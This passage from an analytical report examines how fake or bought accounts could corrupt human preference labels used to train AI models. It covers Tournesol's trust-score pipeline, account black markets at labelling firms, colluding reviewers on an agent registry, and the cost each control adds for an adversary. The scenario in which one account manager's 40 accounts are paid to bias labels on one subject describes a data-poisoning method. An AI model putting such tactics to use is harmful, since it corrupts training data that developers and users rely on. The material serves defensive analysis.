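Vouching has similar limits. If each newcomer needs q vouchers, q hostile members can vouch for any number of fake identities. Even a single party with few resources can gain many identities if honest members check newcomers at different times. In a network with 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted. Douceur concludes that these methods work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone checks all newcomers at once,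 and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of hostile members. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

The result about timing applies to entry tests on a labelling platform. Suppose newcomers must pass a half-hour test. Because the platform admits people all year, one person can pass it for 20 accounts in ten hours. A longer test would take more of the adversary's time, but also more of every genuine annotator's.

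A labelling company has an advantage over Douceur's networks because it can ask for certificates from outside authorities, such as a passport, a phone contract or a university email address. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but that Douceur gives no method for making sure nobody gets two certificates. A platform that relies on an authority is therefore vulnerable to that authority's mistakes.

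### How Tournesol limits trust

On the volunteer platform Tournesol, people compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Its founders wanted each account to belong to a different person, but Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) admitted in *Tournesol* that there was no reliable way to check this at scale. The platform trusts email addresses from organisations where creating many fake ones seems difficult, such as the World Health Organization. It doesn't trust Gmail addresses or personal domains, whose owners could create thousands of addresses.

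Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the six-step pipeline that Tournesol adopted in September 2023. The first step gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users with a trusted email address start at 1 and everyone else starts at 0, but users can vouch for each other. Solidago repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

trust of v = min(1, starting trust of v + 0.8 × Σ (trust of u / (5 + number of people u vouches for)))

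The sum covers every user u who vouches for v. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.13. If the same user vouches for 20 people, each gets 0.032, for a total of 0.64.

Fake accounts can also vouch for each other, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system. An adversary with one trusted email address could open a million other accounts, and their trust scores would add up to at most 4. Solidago therefore limits the combined weight of fake accounts, since their number is unlimited, as Douceur pointed out.

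The second step decides how much each person's opinion of a video counts. Tournesol's users wanted people without trust to have some say, so Solidago raises the voting rights of less trusted raters to a common minimum. For each video, it adds at most 2 + 0.1T in this way, where T is the total trust of the people who rated it. The table shows the most that accounts with zero trust can get, if all ratings are public. (Private ratings count half, because outsiders can't audit them.)

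| Fully trusted raters | Voting rights for untrusted accounts | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 13 | 3.3 | 20% |
| 30 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

In its third step, Solidago uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn each user's comparisons into that user's scores for the videos. Extra comparisons make these scores more certain, but each user still contributes only one score per video. Pooled RLHF has no such limit unless the platform caps labels.

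The fourth step puts everyone's scores on a common scale, using the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1 as a reference. The fifth combines the scores so that each unit of voting rights can move a video's score by at most 0.1. The combined score targets roughly the 20th percentile of people's scores instead of the median, so a video needs high scores from most people to do well. The last step converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100, where a change of 0.1 before conversion becomes about 10 points near the middle.

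### Who is left out, and what still works

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that the email rule excludes most potential contributors. It favours people who work or study at recognised organisations, and vouching mainly helps their acquaintances. Someone with a Gmail address who knows nobody on Tournesol has a trust score of zero. The minimum voting rights give such people some influence, but also give it to fake accounts.

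Fake accounts have the most influence on videos with few trusted raters. Because the score follows the 20th percentile, accounts with more than a fifth of the voting rights can hold down a video that everyone else likes. According to the table, untrusted accounts can have that much if fewer than about 13 fully trusted people have rated the video. Most videos may have fewer than that. In 2024, Tournesol had about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in about 11 on average, and some of those came from the same person. Even if no trusted user has rated a video, untrusted accounts can move its displayed score by at most about 20 points.

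An adversary could also try to influence the common scale. A single vouch from a fully trusted user who vouches for no more than three people is worth at least 0.1, which is enough for a sufficiently active account to join the reference group. Solidago compares scales with robust methods that limit one such account's influence.

Trusted email addresses are a more serious weakness. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* reports that an online shop advertising Gmail accounts from about $1.37 also sells accounts with .edu addresses, which normally belong to American colleges. If an adversary obtained 20 addresses at a domain on Tournesol's list, it would have 20 fully trusted accounts. Hoang and colleagues' simulations don't cover this, because they assume that everyone with a trusted address is honest. The simulations found that a tight limit on each user's influence protected the scores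 from dishonest users, while a looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were honest.

### The market for annotators' accounts

Paid platforms usually check identity documents, but a black market helps people get around those checks. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and posts after the reporters contacted it.

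AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes this trade at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier asks workers for identity documents, tax information and a phone number, and it pays more in rich countries than in poor ones. Some people in poorer countries therefore rent or buy accounts in other people's names. Others do the work for an account owner and split the pay. The workers who contacted the reporters said they used internet connections that appeared to come from homes in the right country.

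The reporters' evidence is partly hearsay. One man offered to open an account with a reporter's Spanish identity and claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but the reporters stopped before uploading any documents. Another seller asked $70 for an account, then asked for more money and never delivered the account. A third man said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he didn't know. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

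Scale AI has also had trouble with work quality. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a programme that Scale ran for Google in 2023 and 2024. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-written text. Former contractors said that many of these people still got paid and that some returned after a ban by hiding their location. Supervisors were told to run submissions through a detector for AI-written text, which would not work on a preference label submitted without any text. Scale disputed the story and said it removed spam before customers received the data.

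Stricter enforcement also hurts honest workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale left spreadsheets about thousands of contractors open to the public. Some labelled people as "cheating", and others listed contractors the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Reviewers with the same funder

A new account costs almost nothing on ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents that runs on several blockchains. Anyone with a digital wallet can rate the agents it lists. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 150,000 ratings from three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026. The median cost of a rating ranged from about a quarter of a cent to five and a half cents.

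They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first source of money, then recalculated the scores without those reviewers.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, because a company that sets up wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. Better evidence is that the largest groups moved through many agents and gave similar scores with the same tags. Xiong and colleagues think this looks automated.

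The groups' goal is less clear. Among agents that other reviewers had also rated, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Someone promoting their own agents would explain only the increase.

### Fraud for pay and attempts to steer a model

None of these reports describes anyone who submitted false labels to change a model. The account sellers wanted money, and the spammers at Scale wanted pay for work they hadn't done. The closest accusation concerns Community Notes, which doesn't train a model. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 Wired article in which insiders claimed that disinformation groups had infiltrated Community Notes.

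The lack of a confirmed case in this reporting is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Accounts that did good work on every subject except one would be harder to recognise than accounts that submit gibberish. Outsiders also see very little of the industry. Dias (2026) writes in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that technology companies rarely disclose which labelling firms they use and that workers often have to sign confidentiality agreements.

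Dias reports that many projects carry only a nickname, so workers don't know who the client is. This secrecy may also protect the models, because an adversary that wants to change one company's model might not know which projects supply its training data.

Fraud for pay still makes steering easier, because it creates groups of accounts that someone else could pay to use. An adversary could pay a person who already manages 40 accounts to have the workers behind them answer questions on one subject in a particular way. The platform would see 40 different identity documents, and the workers might never learn the reason for the instruction.

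### What each control adds to the cost

The prices below are mostly asking prices, and some sellers are probably lying about what they have.

| Control | What it costs the adversary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | From $1.37 per account | Most providers let people open several |
| Phone number | About $3 a month per account, as in the estimate for Community Notes | People can rent extra numbers |
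| Identity and payment checks | $25 to $200 for an account or identity | Real people sell, lend or lose their accounts |
| Device and network signals | Separate-looking equipment for each account | Families and colleagues share connections |
| Waiting period | Rent and delay, such as $18 for six months of a phone number | Sellers stock old accounts |
| Label cap | More accounts for the same number of labels | Limits productive annotators too |
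| Random assignment | More accounts for the same number of labels on one subject | Fails if annotators can skip items freely |
| Detection of correlated answers | Extra ordinary labels as camouflage | Flags genuine people who agree |

The upper price for an identity comes from *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which reports that criminals sell complete invented identities, supposedly good enough to pass identity checks, from $200.

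Controls that raise the price of an account work best together with controls that raise the number of accounts needed. Suppose an adversary wants to submit 1,000 labels about a politician who appears in 2% of the items, and each account costs $70. If accounts can choose their items and have no cap, one account is enough. With a cap of 50 labels per account, the adversary needs 20 accounts, for $1,400. If the platform also assigns items at random, each account will get about one item on the politician, so the adversary needs about 1,000 accounts, for $70,000. If the platform accepted email accounts that cost $1.37 each, those 1,000 accounts would cost only $1,370.

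This calculation leaves out the fact that paid platforms also pay the adversary. The seller who asked $70 for an Outlier account claimed that it earned $35 an hour. If so, two hours of work would cover the price. A high account price therefore deters an adversary less on a paid platform than on a volunteer one, unless the platform catches the account before paying it.

Identity checks do little against stolen accounts, because an adversary who stole an annotator's account would also take over its verified identity, its age and its good record. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a shop that advertises data from infected computers, including passwords and login cookies, from $0.25. The security company Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the data were real and recent, but it didn't verify any purchases,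 and the article doesn't suggest that the shop specialises in annotators. Real accounts on other kinds of platforms are traded in large numbers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 social media accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces in about five months, and Fortune (2025) reported on Facebook groups that rent and sell the accounts of Uber and DoorDash drivers.

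A platform can instead look for accounts that seem to belong together, but this produces many false alarms when most accounts are genuine. Suppose a network check flags 90% of controlled accounts and 3% of genuine ones. On a platform with 20 controlled accounts and 980 genuine ones, it would flag 18 controlled accounts and 29 genuine ones, so most of the accounts banned would be genuine. Checking the flagged accounts for correlated answers, with the same error rates, would leave about 16 controlled accounts and one genuine one if the two checks' errors were independent. They probably aren't, because people who live together share an internet connection and often have similar political views.

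A milder response is to limit the influence of suspicious groups without banning anyone. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the combined weight of all wallets with the same funder. A labelling platform could do the same for accounts that send their pay to the same place. A family of four would lose some influence but keep their jobs.

### Contractors, volunteers and product users

Closed pools of contractors have the strictest entry checks. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, several companies that recruit experts for AI training use an AI avatar to interview applicants, and one of them, Mercor, claims to accept 1% to 2%. At that rate, an adversary with average applicants would need 50 to 100 applications for each account. But the person who passes the interview may not do the work, because account owners can pass it themselves and then rent out their accounts. Small pools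 also give each account a lot of influence, as in Anthropic's early project, where about 20 workers wrote most of the data.

An open volunteer platform can't demand much from people it doesn't pay, so it has to accept many accounts it knows little about. It therefore depends more on limits such as Tournesol's trust scores or the six-month waiting period on Community Notes. One advantage is that nobody earns wages by running fake accounts on it.

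Companies that train on feedback from product users know the least about each rater, though they often have the most raters. Most users almost never give feedback, so an adversary's accounts can supply a larger share of the ratings than their share of users. A company can hardly require proof of identity to click a thumbs-up button, but it can ignore ratings from new accounts and cap how many it uses from each account. It could also ask randomly chosen users about particular responses and compare their answers with the unprompted clicks, much as X now does with its notes.
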